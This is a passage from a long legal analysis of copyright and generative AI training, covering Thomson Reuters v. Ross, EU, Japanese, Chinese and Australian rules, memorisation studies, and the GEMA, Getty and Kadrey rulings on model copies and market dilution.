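Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross in February 2025. An expert for Ross had said that the memo questions based on 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas felt qualified to compare the texts himself because he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes," as Frankfurt Kurnit quote him, and he found that Ross had undoubtedly copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

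He then went through the four fair use factors:

- **The purpose of the use** favoured Thomson Reuters. Ross was a business, and it used the headnotes to build a rival research tool.
- **The nature of the work** favoured Ross. Headnotes are original enough for copyright, but writing one involves much less creativity than writing a novel.
- **The amount taken** also favoured Ross, because its users received opinions and no headnotes.
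- **The effect on the market** favoured Thomson Reuters, and Bibas gave this factor the most weight. Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and its copying could also harm a potential market for headnotes as training data.

His last point conflicts with Chhabria's because he counts the loss of a training fee as harm to the owner. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, Thomson Reuters repeated the argument on appeal. It also said that Ross had gone to LegalEase only after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence.

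At the June 2026 hearing, Ross's lawyer argued that the same appeals court's April decision required the judges to reverse Bibas's ruling on fair use (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). The April case was a dispute between a standards body and UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes.

The three judges unanimously ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September. Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose "highly similar" to Thomson Reuters's own. Ross also competed with Westlaw. Its advertisements had compared the two products directly, its executives hoped its product would be a substitute, and some law firms had switched. On the nature of the work, she found that the headnotes had the creative spark copyright requires. Ross lost even though none of Westlaw's writing reached its customers.

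In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want wide access to their work, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a statement of an idea if there are only a few ways to express the idea. This is a serious objection to protecting headnotes, because an editor who must state a rule of law accurately in a sentence or two has little choice of words, and Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language. Bibas limited the problem by counting only headnotes that differed clearly from the opinions, but a difference in wording does not prove that many other wordings were available.

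### What the ruling means for generative models

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect the parties in pending AI lawsuits to test its reasoning almost immediately. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the copyright owners' view. The ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York and California, where many of the large AI cases are.

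Part of the Ross ruling applies fairly directly to generative models. Udio argued that copying behind the scenes has always been fair use if the resulting product does not infringe. Ross lost even though its product did not infringe, so a developer in Delaware can't defend its training merely by showing that its model makes lawful imitations.

The comparison of purposes in Ross is harder to apply to generative models. A general chatbot trained on a thriller may be used mostly for help with tax forms and computer code, which is a different purpose from the thriller's. A music generator trained on records to make more music is closer to Ross, as is the model trained on the illustrator's 200 pictures if the developer sells its output to magazines that would otherwise have hired her. Even then, Ross used headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to lead a lawyer from a question to a passage,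 whereas the picture of a football match does not serve the purpose of any particular picture of hers and competes with her only through its style.

### The cases against OpenAI

The New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023, have moved more slowly than *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. In April 2025, a judicial panel brought together the claims by novelists, newspapers and other publishers before Judge Sidney Stein. In October 2025, Stein ruled on ChatGPT's summaries but did not decide whether fair use applied.

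Much of the dispute since then has been about evidence. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The conversations could show how often ChatGPT repeats articles and whether people use it in place of a newspaper. Both bear on market harm. The authors also want to know why OpenAI deleted two collections of books that they say came from a pirate library, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce internal messages about the deletion. The Anthropic settlement helps explain their interest. If Stein followed Alsup, they could win a large sum over the downloads even if he held that the training was fair.

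### The European exceptions

The EU has no general fair use defence, but a 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). The directive defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information" (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for TDM if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. For material on the internet, the owner should make the reservation in a machine-readable form.

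The developer in the example runs a business, so it would have to rely on article 4. It can copy the illustrator's pictures without paying if she has not objected. If she has used the proper form to exclude crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, the developer needs a licence.

The proper form for a reservation of rights has been hard to settle. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that published a free list of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check by software whether the description matched. The agency's terms forbade automated programs. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, although companies use its list to train commercial models. The court also suggested that a reservation in ordinary language might be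 machine-readable, given that software can now process such language.

In December 2025 Hamburg's higher court also ruled for LAION. It thought the general exception applied as well, because the technology available when LAION downloaded the photograph in 2021 could not reliably interpret the agency's terms. The court allowed a further appeal. Both decisions were about preparing a dataset, and LAION did not train a model on the photograph. But a developer that collects pictures for training first prepares a dataset in much the same way.

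### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on training generative AI on protected works. Its first case on generative AI comes from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, which sued Google in Hungary over chatbot answers that drew on its articles and over the training of Google's Gemini models. One answer was about a Hungarian singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium near Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, whose Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google.

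In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the Court to be cautious in a case that many see as a chance to settle the rules for AI training.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November and recommended that the Court decline to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relied on a special right over the online use of press publications, but Szpunar did not consider training an online use.

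He answered the questions anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) had suggested that training may involve copying, and he accepted that it does, but he thought article 4 generally permits it. He also concluded that the "three-step test", an international limit on copyright exceptions, does not require a narrower reading. Under that test, an exception must cover a special case, must not interfere with normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably harm the owner.

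A developer must still respect two limits, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*. It may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar mentioned robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may collect from a website, as a common way to opt out. He thought even a sentence in a site's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. His view allows for the first Hamburg court's suggestion without contradicting the second court's reason for rejecting the agency's terms in 2021.

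On this reading, Anthropic could not have relied on article 4 for its seven million pirated copies, even for training. EU law would be stricter than Chhabria about where the works came from. It would be more lenient than the American appeals court about a developer's purpose, since Ross's aim of competing with Thomson Reuters would not by itself take it outside article 4. Thomson Reuters could have opted out, however.

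Most of the opinion is about Gemini's answers. The chatbot can look up web pages while composing a reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar thought that an answer can repeat the facts in an article without infringing, but may infringe if it recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that readers no longer need the original, or if the chatbot bypassed a paywall to get the article. Google would be responsible if such use were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against it. The headline of Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026) is therefore accurate about the answers, but the opinion mostly favoured Google on training.

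Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion depends on 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, and he says no competition authority has found that they can. His objection also matters for opting out, because a right to refuse is worth most to an owner whose refusal would harm the developer. A developer can easily do without one illustrator's 200 pictures unless it specifically wants her style.

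An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, though the Court often agrees with it. The judges have begun deliberating, and Cornelißen reported in November that they had not set a date for a judgment.

### Does opting out work?

An opt-out has to be in a form that software can recognise, and many artists do not control the websites where their pictures appear. If a fan reposts the flooded street, a robots.txt file on the illustrator's own site does not cover the copy. Opting out also does not undo past training. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, supports the EU's approach but accepts that it needs standard, machine-readable reservations. Some standardisation may be coming, as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against training, according to Cornelißen.

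Biga also argues that creators keep their copyright protection at the output stage, so training is not the only point at which the law can protect them. That protection helps a novelist whose chapters a chatbot reproduces word for word, but it does little for the illustrator, because the picture of a football match in her style infringes nothing. She could charge only for permission to train on her pictures, and only if she opted out before the developer copied them.

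### Enjoyment in Japan

Japan's rule is broader than the EU's and has no opt-out. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows any use of a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the article's examples. Software that calculates statistics from a novel or picture does not enjoy it as a reader or viewer would, so a company can generally copy such works for training, even for profit.

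Japan's exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. In its 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database sold for data analysis. Headnotes arranged and licensed as training data might count as such a database, so Thomson Reuters could have had an argument in Japan too. The agency also tells developers to avoid pirate sites. In its view, copying from one can still fall within the exception, but a developer that knowingly uses such sites is more likely to be responsible if its model later produces infringing output.

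Article 30-4 does not cover the copying if a developer trains a model even partly so that users can enjoy the expression in the training works. This matters most for fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a general model on a small set of works, often by one creator.

Under the guidance, the developer could probably fine-tune on the illustrator's 200 pictures if it wanted only her style. In the agency's view, red outlines, long necks and a fondness for teal and ochre are ideas, and wanting to reproduce ideas is not a purpose of enjoying expression. But a creator's works may share protected expression as well as a style. If the girl in the yellow raincoat appears in most of the pictures, always drawn in the same distinctive way, and the developer wants its model to draw her, then the developer intends users to enjoy protected expression and needs a licence for the training copies.

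Developers rarely write such intentions down, so a court would have to infer them. The guidance accepts that very frequent outputs containing the training works' expression may suggest that the developer intended them. If a model kept producing the girl when users asked for a football match, that would be evidence against its developer. The outputs therefore affect whether the training was lawful, which was not the case for Ross. The agency's line is sensible in principle but can be hard to apply, because it relies on the same distinction between shared style and shared expression that makes the third and fourth flooded streets hard to separate.

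### China's lawful sources

China has neither a TDM exception nor a statute that makes training an infringement. The 2023 Interim Measures, which guided the Guangzhou court, require providers to respect intellectual property when training models and to use data and models from lawful sources. They leave open the main question of whether copying a picture for training infringes its copyright. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that a company keeps to itself.

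Commercial training fits poorly within the permitted uses listed in China's Copyright Law, which include copying for private study and making small numbers of copies for teaching or scientific research. In 2011, however, the Supreme People's Court told judges that in special circumstances they could weigh factors much like those of American fair use. The Hangzhou courts leaned toward this approach in the Ultraman case, saying that the law should be relatively tolerant of copying for training as long as the developer did not aim to reproduce the works' original expression and did not unreasonably harm their owners. But the case concerned a platform that hosted its users' models, so these remarks did not decide whether a developer may train without permission.

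Four illustrators sued in the Beijing Internet Court over the use of their pictures to train Trik AI, an image generator connected with the social media app Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote. They had posted their work on the app, and in 2023 they noticed that Trik AI's pictures looked like theirs. The court heard the case in June 2024 and had published no judgment more than a year later.

The illustrators have an advantage that most artists lack, because the company they are suing already had their pictures on its servers. That makes access easy to believe, though it doesn't prove that anyone used the pictures for training. Hosting the pictures may also help the company's defence, since social media companies usually require users to license what they post. The court may have to decide whether a general clause about using content covers training a program that competes with the people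 who agreed to it. Users who posted drawings to show them to other users would hardly expect the clause to cover that. If the court finds that resemblance in style alone does not infringe, the case will depend on the claim over training.

### Australia's refusal

Australia has no fair use defence. Its fair dealing exceptions cover listed purposes such as research or study, criticism, parody and news reporting. Commercial training does not fit easily under any of them. A developer that copied the 200 pictures onto a server in Sydney would normally need the illustrator's permission.

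In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, asked whether Australia should adopt a copyright exception for text and data mining. Technology companies wanted one, but writers, musicians and news publishers objected strongly. On 26 October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. She asked an advisory group of copyright owners, technology companies and others to consider whether to create a paid collective licence for AI or leave licensing to voluntary agreements. She also asked the group to look at a cheaper way to bring small copyright claims.

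The options under consideration since September 2026 include licensing and a safe harbour. Under voluntary licensing, the illustrator can refuse, but a developer has to find her and negotiate, and a large developer may leave her out. Under a compulsory collective licence, she could not refuse. The developer would make a set payment to use her pictures, and a collecting society would share the money among the owners. Her share could be very small if the society divided the money among everyone whose work was in a general training set, although a higher payment would be easier to justify for a model fine-tuned only on her pictures.

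A safe harbour would protect developers from some or all copyright claims if they met certain conditions. If those conditions included paying for a licence, the safe harbour would mostly save developers from uncertainty about works whose owners they could not find. If developers only had to keep records and respect opt-outs, it would be close to the TDM exception that Rowland refused.

None of these options would cover much on its own, because a company that trains its model in California or Tokyo makes its copies outside Australia. The Australian illustrator would have to rely on American or Japanese law, even if the company sold pictures of football matches in her style to magazines in Melbourne. To get her paid, Australia would have to attach a condition to selling the model in Australia as well as to training it.

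## Whether a trained model contains copies

The Australian illustrator would have a stronger case if a model trained abroad were itself a copy of her pictures and the developer offered it for download in Australia. Whether a model counts as a copy depends mainly on whether anyone can get a particular work back out of it.

Suppose two companies each train an image model on her 200 pictures. The first model can produce any scene in her style, but no prompt makes it reproduce her picture of the flooded street. The second reproduces that picture whenever someone asks for a girl rowing a bathtub. A judge would probably compare the first model to a student who had studied her pictures. The second is more like a compressed photograph, which is also stored as numbers that software turns back into a picture.

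A developer's claim that its model holds only statistics therefore proves little, as does proof that the developer trained on an artist's work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, complain that both sides in American lawsuits oversimplify in these ways. They set out to measure how much of specific books certain models had kept.

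### Measuring memorisation

Text is easier to test than pictures because a computer can compare it word for word. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability that it will produce a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated from the text before it. For 50 tokens,

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

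If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce the passage in about 61% of attempts. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. A model that had only learned how a novelist writes would usually spread its probability over several reasonable continuations. With just two equally likely choices at each token, it would produce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. A high probability for a long, distinctive passage is therefore good evidence that the model has retained it.

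Cooper and colleagues applied this measure to 14 models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They drew half at random and chose the rest, including famous novels and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved forward ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least one in a thousand.

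Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 2024 model. Passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91%. For Pythia 12B, a smaller model also trained on Books3, passages meeting the 1% threshold covered only 0.4% of the book. Llama had also memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but retained only about 0.6% of passages across Books3. A developer who calls memorisation a rare bug may therefore be right about the average book, even if its model contains a whole novel.

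These figures are for short passages, and each test gave the model the real text that came just before the passage, which a user without the book would not have. But Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter*, starting from the book's first few words.

They also checked that the method did not mistake text the model could guess for text it had memorized. On four books published after Llama's training, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of those novels, the most likely of about 62,000 other passages had roughly a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated.

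Results differed even between claimants in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Llama had kept less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but when the researchers supplied more of the preceding text, it could produce most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* in pieces of 50 tokens. This makes class actions harder, because evidence about one author's book proves little about another's. It also limits how far developers can rely on Chhabria's finding that nobody could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any claimant's book, since the publisher of *Harry Potter* would have had much better evidence.

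Exact matching misses copies with small changes, which may also infringe. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five edits. Larger models were generally more likely to reproduce text.

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most commercial models, so they must rely on outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books. The researchers extracted two entire novels, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in early 2025. More often, they got part of the first chapter before the text diverged from the book. They ran most tests only once, so the models may have memorised more.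 Fourteen books are also too few to rank the companies or to say much about newer models. The legal effect of such an output also varies by country, since *1984* is still in copyright in the United States but not in the EU or Australia.

### Song lyrics in Munich

Before it won its case against Suno, the German royalty society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), is about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT.

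OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, without letting it search the web. It returned large parts of five of the lyrics. For the other four, it correctly reproduced a verse, a refrain or a few lines and made up other parts. In some chats, the lawyers used customised versions of ChatGPT they had set up as experts on song lyrics, but they supplied none of the words.

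OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show that a user can do this, it gave ChatGPT thirteen riddles whose answers together made lines from two of the songs. One asked for 6 times 6, to get the "36" in "36 Grad". The judges thought the riddles helped GEMA more than OpenAI, because GEMA's short questions contained no such clues.

The judges concluded that the lyrics were in the models, since texts so long and complex do not come out by chance. In German law, any physical fixation of a work is a reproduction if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a device. The EU directive behind that law covers copies made in any way and in any form. So the judges did not think it mattered that the lyrics existed only as probabilities, or that nobody could point to where in the model a song was stored. They compared the models to MP3 files, which discard part of the original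 sound, and to a kind of JPEG file that scatters a picture's data.

This reasoning is convincing for the words that ChatGPT reproduced. The judges also wrote that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely, but the outputs supported that for only some of the songs. This made little difference to the result, because the judges protected even four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", which total 15 words.

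OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining. The judges accepted that the exception covers the copies a developer makes to assemble training data, but they did not extend it to copies that remain in the model and serve no further analysis. They added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. That would be a severe rule for general language models, because their developers can rarely rule out memorisation.

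LG München I also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the company had chosen the training data and designed the models, while users had not determined what the answers would contain. A user who deliberately steers a model to a protected text may take over that responsibility. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters infringed their personality rights.

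OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, which the court has yet to calculate. OpenAI asked for six months to comply, but the judges refused because the company had known about GEMA's complaint for a year and had itself said that training a new model took six months.

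OpenAI appealed to Munich's Higher Regional Court, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). Hogan Lovells note that both sides had suggested asking the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the directive first, but the Munich judges did not. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judges pointed to *Like Company v. Google* as a case that would clarify EU law. That case may not clarify much about models if the Court of Justice takes Szpunar's advice and declines to answer the questions about training.

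### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, Justice Joanna Smith decided Getty's case against Stability AI in London. Getty had already dropped its claim over training. Its main remaining claim, apart from the one over watermarks, was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies that someone else made.

Under section 27(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion met this definition because training the model in the UK would have required copying Getty's photographs. But as the law firm Burges Salmon explains, Getty did not claim that the model was a copy of the photographs or stored any of them.

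Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a downloadable model can be an article. But she rejected the claim because she thought an infringing copy has to be a copy, and on the evidence the weights had never stored any of Getty's photographs. In the passage Mondaq quotes, she did not think it was enough that the developer had copied photographs when making the model.

Getty's argument has some support in the wording of section 27(3), which concerns how an article was made rather than what it contains. But the argument could lead to odd results. If a historian illegally photocopied a few articles while researching a book, the finished book might be an infringing copy even if it contained none of their wording.

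Smith gave Getty permission to appeal and said the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty was due to argue it before the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Taylor Wessing (2026) think the appeal judges could reach the same result as Smith for different reasons, especially if they consult the parliamentary debates on the Act.

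### How far the rulings conflict

These cases conflict less than a win for copyright owners in Germany and for AI companies in Britain would suggest, because most of the difference comes from what the claimants argued and could prove. GEMA argued that the models contained the lyrics, and it had outputs as evidence. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs.

The works also differed in how often they were likely to appear in the training data. The Munich judges noted that models are thought to memorise mainly what appears there many times. Fans post the words of a hit song on many websites, whereas an ordinary agency photograph may appear only once among billions of pictures. Researchers have recovered some heavily duplicated pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the owner of a very widely copied photograph might have done better than Getty.

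The statutes explain less of the difference. British law also treats electronic storage as copying, so Smith could probably have found an infringing copy if Getty had shown that a user could recover one of its photographs. Slaughter and May similarly say that her ruling lets a company import a model it trained abroad, provided that the weights do not store the work. The Munich judges did not say that a model is a copy of everything in its training data. If Getty won its appeal on section 27(3), British law would become stricter than the Munich ruling in one respect, because a model could then be an infringing copy without containing any work.

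### What American judges have said

American judges have mostly dealt with this question in passing. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which people can perceive it with the aid of a machine. That definition seems broad enough to include a server's disk that holds text a model has memorised.

In an early ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2023, however, Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to treat Llama itself as an adaptation of the authors' books. The authors had argued that the model was an infringing work because it could not function without what it had extracted from the books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* in 2024, Orrick let the artists pursue their claim that Stable Diffusion contained their pictures. He did not think a mathematical form ruled out the claim at such an early stage. These rulings are easier to reconcile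 if a model is a copy only of the works that someone can recover from it.

Even if a model contains copies, its developer may have a defence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Claude had retained compressed copies of their books, and he still considered the training fair use. Cooper and colleagues expect fair use to be harder to establish for models like Llama, because the developer distributes the weights, and any copies in them.

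### Distribution, import and deletion

If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, Meta may be distributing the novel whenever someone downloads the model, and the person who downloads it makes another copy. This could be a serious problem for developers who publish their weights, since they cannot recall files that thousands of people have saved. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access does not distribute the weights, but it may still infringe in the country where the servers are.

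That gives developers a reason to keep their servers elsewhere. Taylor Wessing point out that Stability brought weights into Britain only for the downloadable version of its model, because the web version ran on servers abroad. If Getty won its appeal, Stability might avoid liability for importing the model by offering only the web version.

Suno trained its model in the United States, but a hosting provider kept it on servers in Germany to reduce delays for users there. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) forbade Suno to store GEMA's songs in Germany as parameters of a model, or to offer such a model there. It also forbade Suno to copy the songs in the United States to train a music model, which is a broad order for a German court.

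GEMA argued in the Suno case that output filters only keep songs out of the outputs and leave them in the model. In the OpenAI case, the judges had already said that a reproduction can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. A developer with an effective filter might therefore defeat a claim over its outputs in Munich and still lose one over the model.

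Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in its 2024 guidance that a trained model is not normally a copy of the works used in training, but may be one if it often produces output similar to a particular work. The work's copyright owner could then ask a court to order the model's destruction. Australia's rule on importing articles for sale is close to the one Getty relied on, since it also depends on whether making the article in Australia would have infringed copyright. Australian owners may try Getty's argument if it succeeds in London, although judges would first have to decide whether downloading a model counts as importing an article.

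American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them. Cooper and colleagues compare a model that contains infringing copies to bootleg DVDs, which American courts have ordered people to destroy. *The New York Times* asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models when it sued in 2023. But a bootleg DVD usually holds little except the film, whereas deleting a large model because it contains a copy of one novel would also destroy its ability to translate letters and write computer code. American judges may refuse to order destruction, and German law forbids it when it would be disproportionate.

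A ban on using the model can have much the same effect as deletion. The Munich judges left open whether proportionality limits such a ban. They saw no special hardship for OpenAI, which could buy a licence, and noted that other companies also offered language models. Such a ban gives the copyright owner a strong position in licence negotiations, but a weaker one if the model is old. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany more than six months before the judgment.

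The illustrator could ask for a similar order against the model that outputs her picture of a flooded street, but the company could comply by training a new model without that picture.

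## Market harm from imitation and proposals to protect style

If the company trained its new model on the illustrator's other 199 pictures, the model could still generate pictures of football matches in her style, and she probably could not sue over those outputs. But a US court might count those outputs against the company when deciding whether copying the 199 pictures was fair use. Under this theory, called market dilution, a large number of new works can harm the market for the originals even if none of them infringes copyright.

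A company that lost on this ground would be liable for the copies it made in training, but not for the pictures of football matches. It could buy a licence to train on her pictures and keep selling imitations of them.

### Spy novels and schoolchildren

Judge Vince Chhabria set out the theory of market harm in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He described the purpose of copyright as preserving people's incentive to create. A generative model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. If a company copies books to build such a model, authors may earn less and have less reason to write more. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, uses the term "indirect substitution" for this harm. For example, a reader who would have bought one spy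 novel buys a different one that copies nothing from the first.

Chhabria expected the harm to vary with the type of book. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not. He was less sure about memoirs, because people read them for their authors. Typical romance and spy novels seemed more vulnerable than classics like *The Catcher in the Rye*. He also worried that AI books might keep "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*.

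Judge William Alsup had rejected a similar argument two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. He thought copyright law was not concerned with that kind of competition. Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that one person can use to generate endless books.

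Chhabria is right that the difference in scale is enormous, but this does not fully answer Alsup's point, which was about the kind of harm. If a thousand former schoolchildren became successful novelists, they could take many readers from an older author, who would have no claim against their school. The analogy would be closer if the school had photocopied the author's books for its pupils. A court would then have to decide whether to excuse the photocopying, and it is not obvious that the court should ignore what the pupils later wrote.

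Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had offered no evidence of dilution. According to Legal Newsline, Meta had pointed out that there was no evidence its training had reduced book sales. Chhabria's decision did not depend on his discussion of dilution, so that discussion does not bind other judges.

### The government on both sides

Two parts of the US government have since disagreed about dilution. The Copyright Office published an advance version of its report on AI training in May 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Office supported the theory, noting that the statute refers to the "effect" of a use on the market without limiting the kind of effect. In its main example, companies put thousands of AI romance novels on sale, and readers probably buy fewer of the human-written ones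 used in training. The Office also thought that a model could harm an artist's market by producing work in a similar style, and that AI songs could dilute the royalties that musicians share. For example, if a streaming service divides a fixed sum by number of plays and AI tracks get a tenth of the plays, everyone else shares nine-tenths of the money.

The Office admitted that this theory of market harm was "uncharted territory". *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, quotes that admission and argues that the theory is also unconstitutional, because the US Constitution allows copyright to promote progress. That seems to go too far, since the Supreme Court usually lets Congress decide how copyright should promote progress. It is easier to argue that Congress never meant the fair use statute to cover this kind of harm.

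The Justice Department took the opposite side on 1 September 2026. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York cases against OpenAI, urges Judge Sidney Stein to treat training on written works as fair use. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that the department called Chhabria's treatment of market harm "deeply flawed". *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarises the department's two main objections. The first is that training and output are separate uses, so a court judging the training should not count the effects of outputs. The second is that a new work in the same genre does not cause a harm that copyright law recognises if it is not substantially similar to the old one. Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic* adds that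 the department also faulted Chhabria for paying too little attention to the public benefits of language models.

The argument for separating training from output became harder to defend four weeks later, when the Third Circuit counted competition from Ross's finished product against the company. Ross had built a direct rival to a single product, so the judges did not need to adopt the dilution theory. They also considered Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best", according to the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026).

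The objection about genre is stronger. The Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that copyright law does not compensate an author whose sales collapse because a parody makes people dislike the original, so some lost sales don't count as market harm. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), Sag agrees with the Department of Justice that copyright protects expression and does not protect authors from competition as such.

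Chhabria's dilution theory would make an AI developer liable for copying an author's books, but it would not let the author block competing books. The digital rights group EFF has told Stein, correctly, that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, could not use copyright to keep competing AI-assisted romances off the market.

Supporters of the theory also have to prove that this copying caused the harm. A model that had never trained on Quinn's books could still write plenty of romances using what it learned from other novelists. Removing the books of every living romance writer from the training data might make a much bigger difference. The harm is therefore easier to see for authors as a group than for any one of them, although each author can sue only over her own books.

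Stein is free to ignore the Justice Department, and its position may not have had wide support within the government. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies. Stein also has 56 briefs from outside groups to consider: 29 supporting the authors and publishers, 19 supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 supporting neither side. At least 44 of them discuss dilution, according to Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that as the company's models improved, genre fiction writers would worry more about losing Amazon sales to them.

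A judge in California may rule on related questions first, in a case music publishers brought against Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in October 2026, she seemed open to the argument that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

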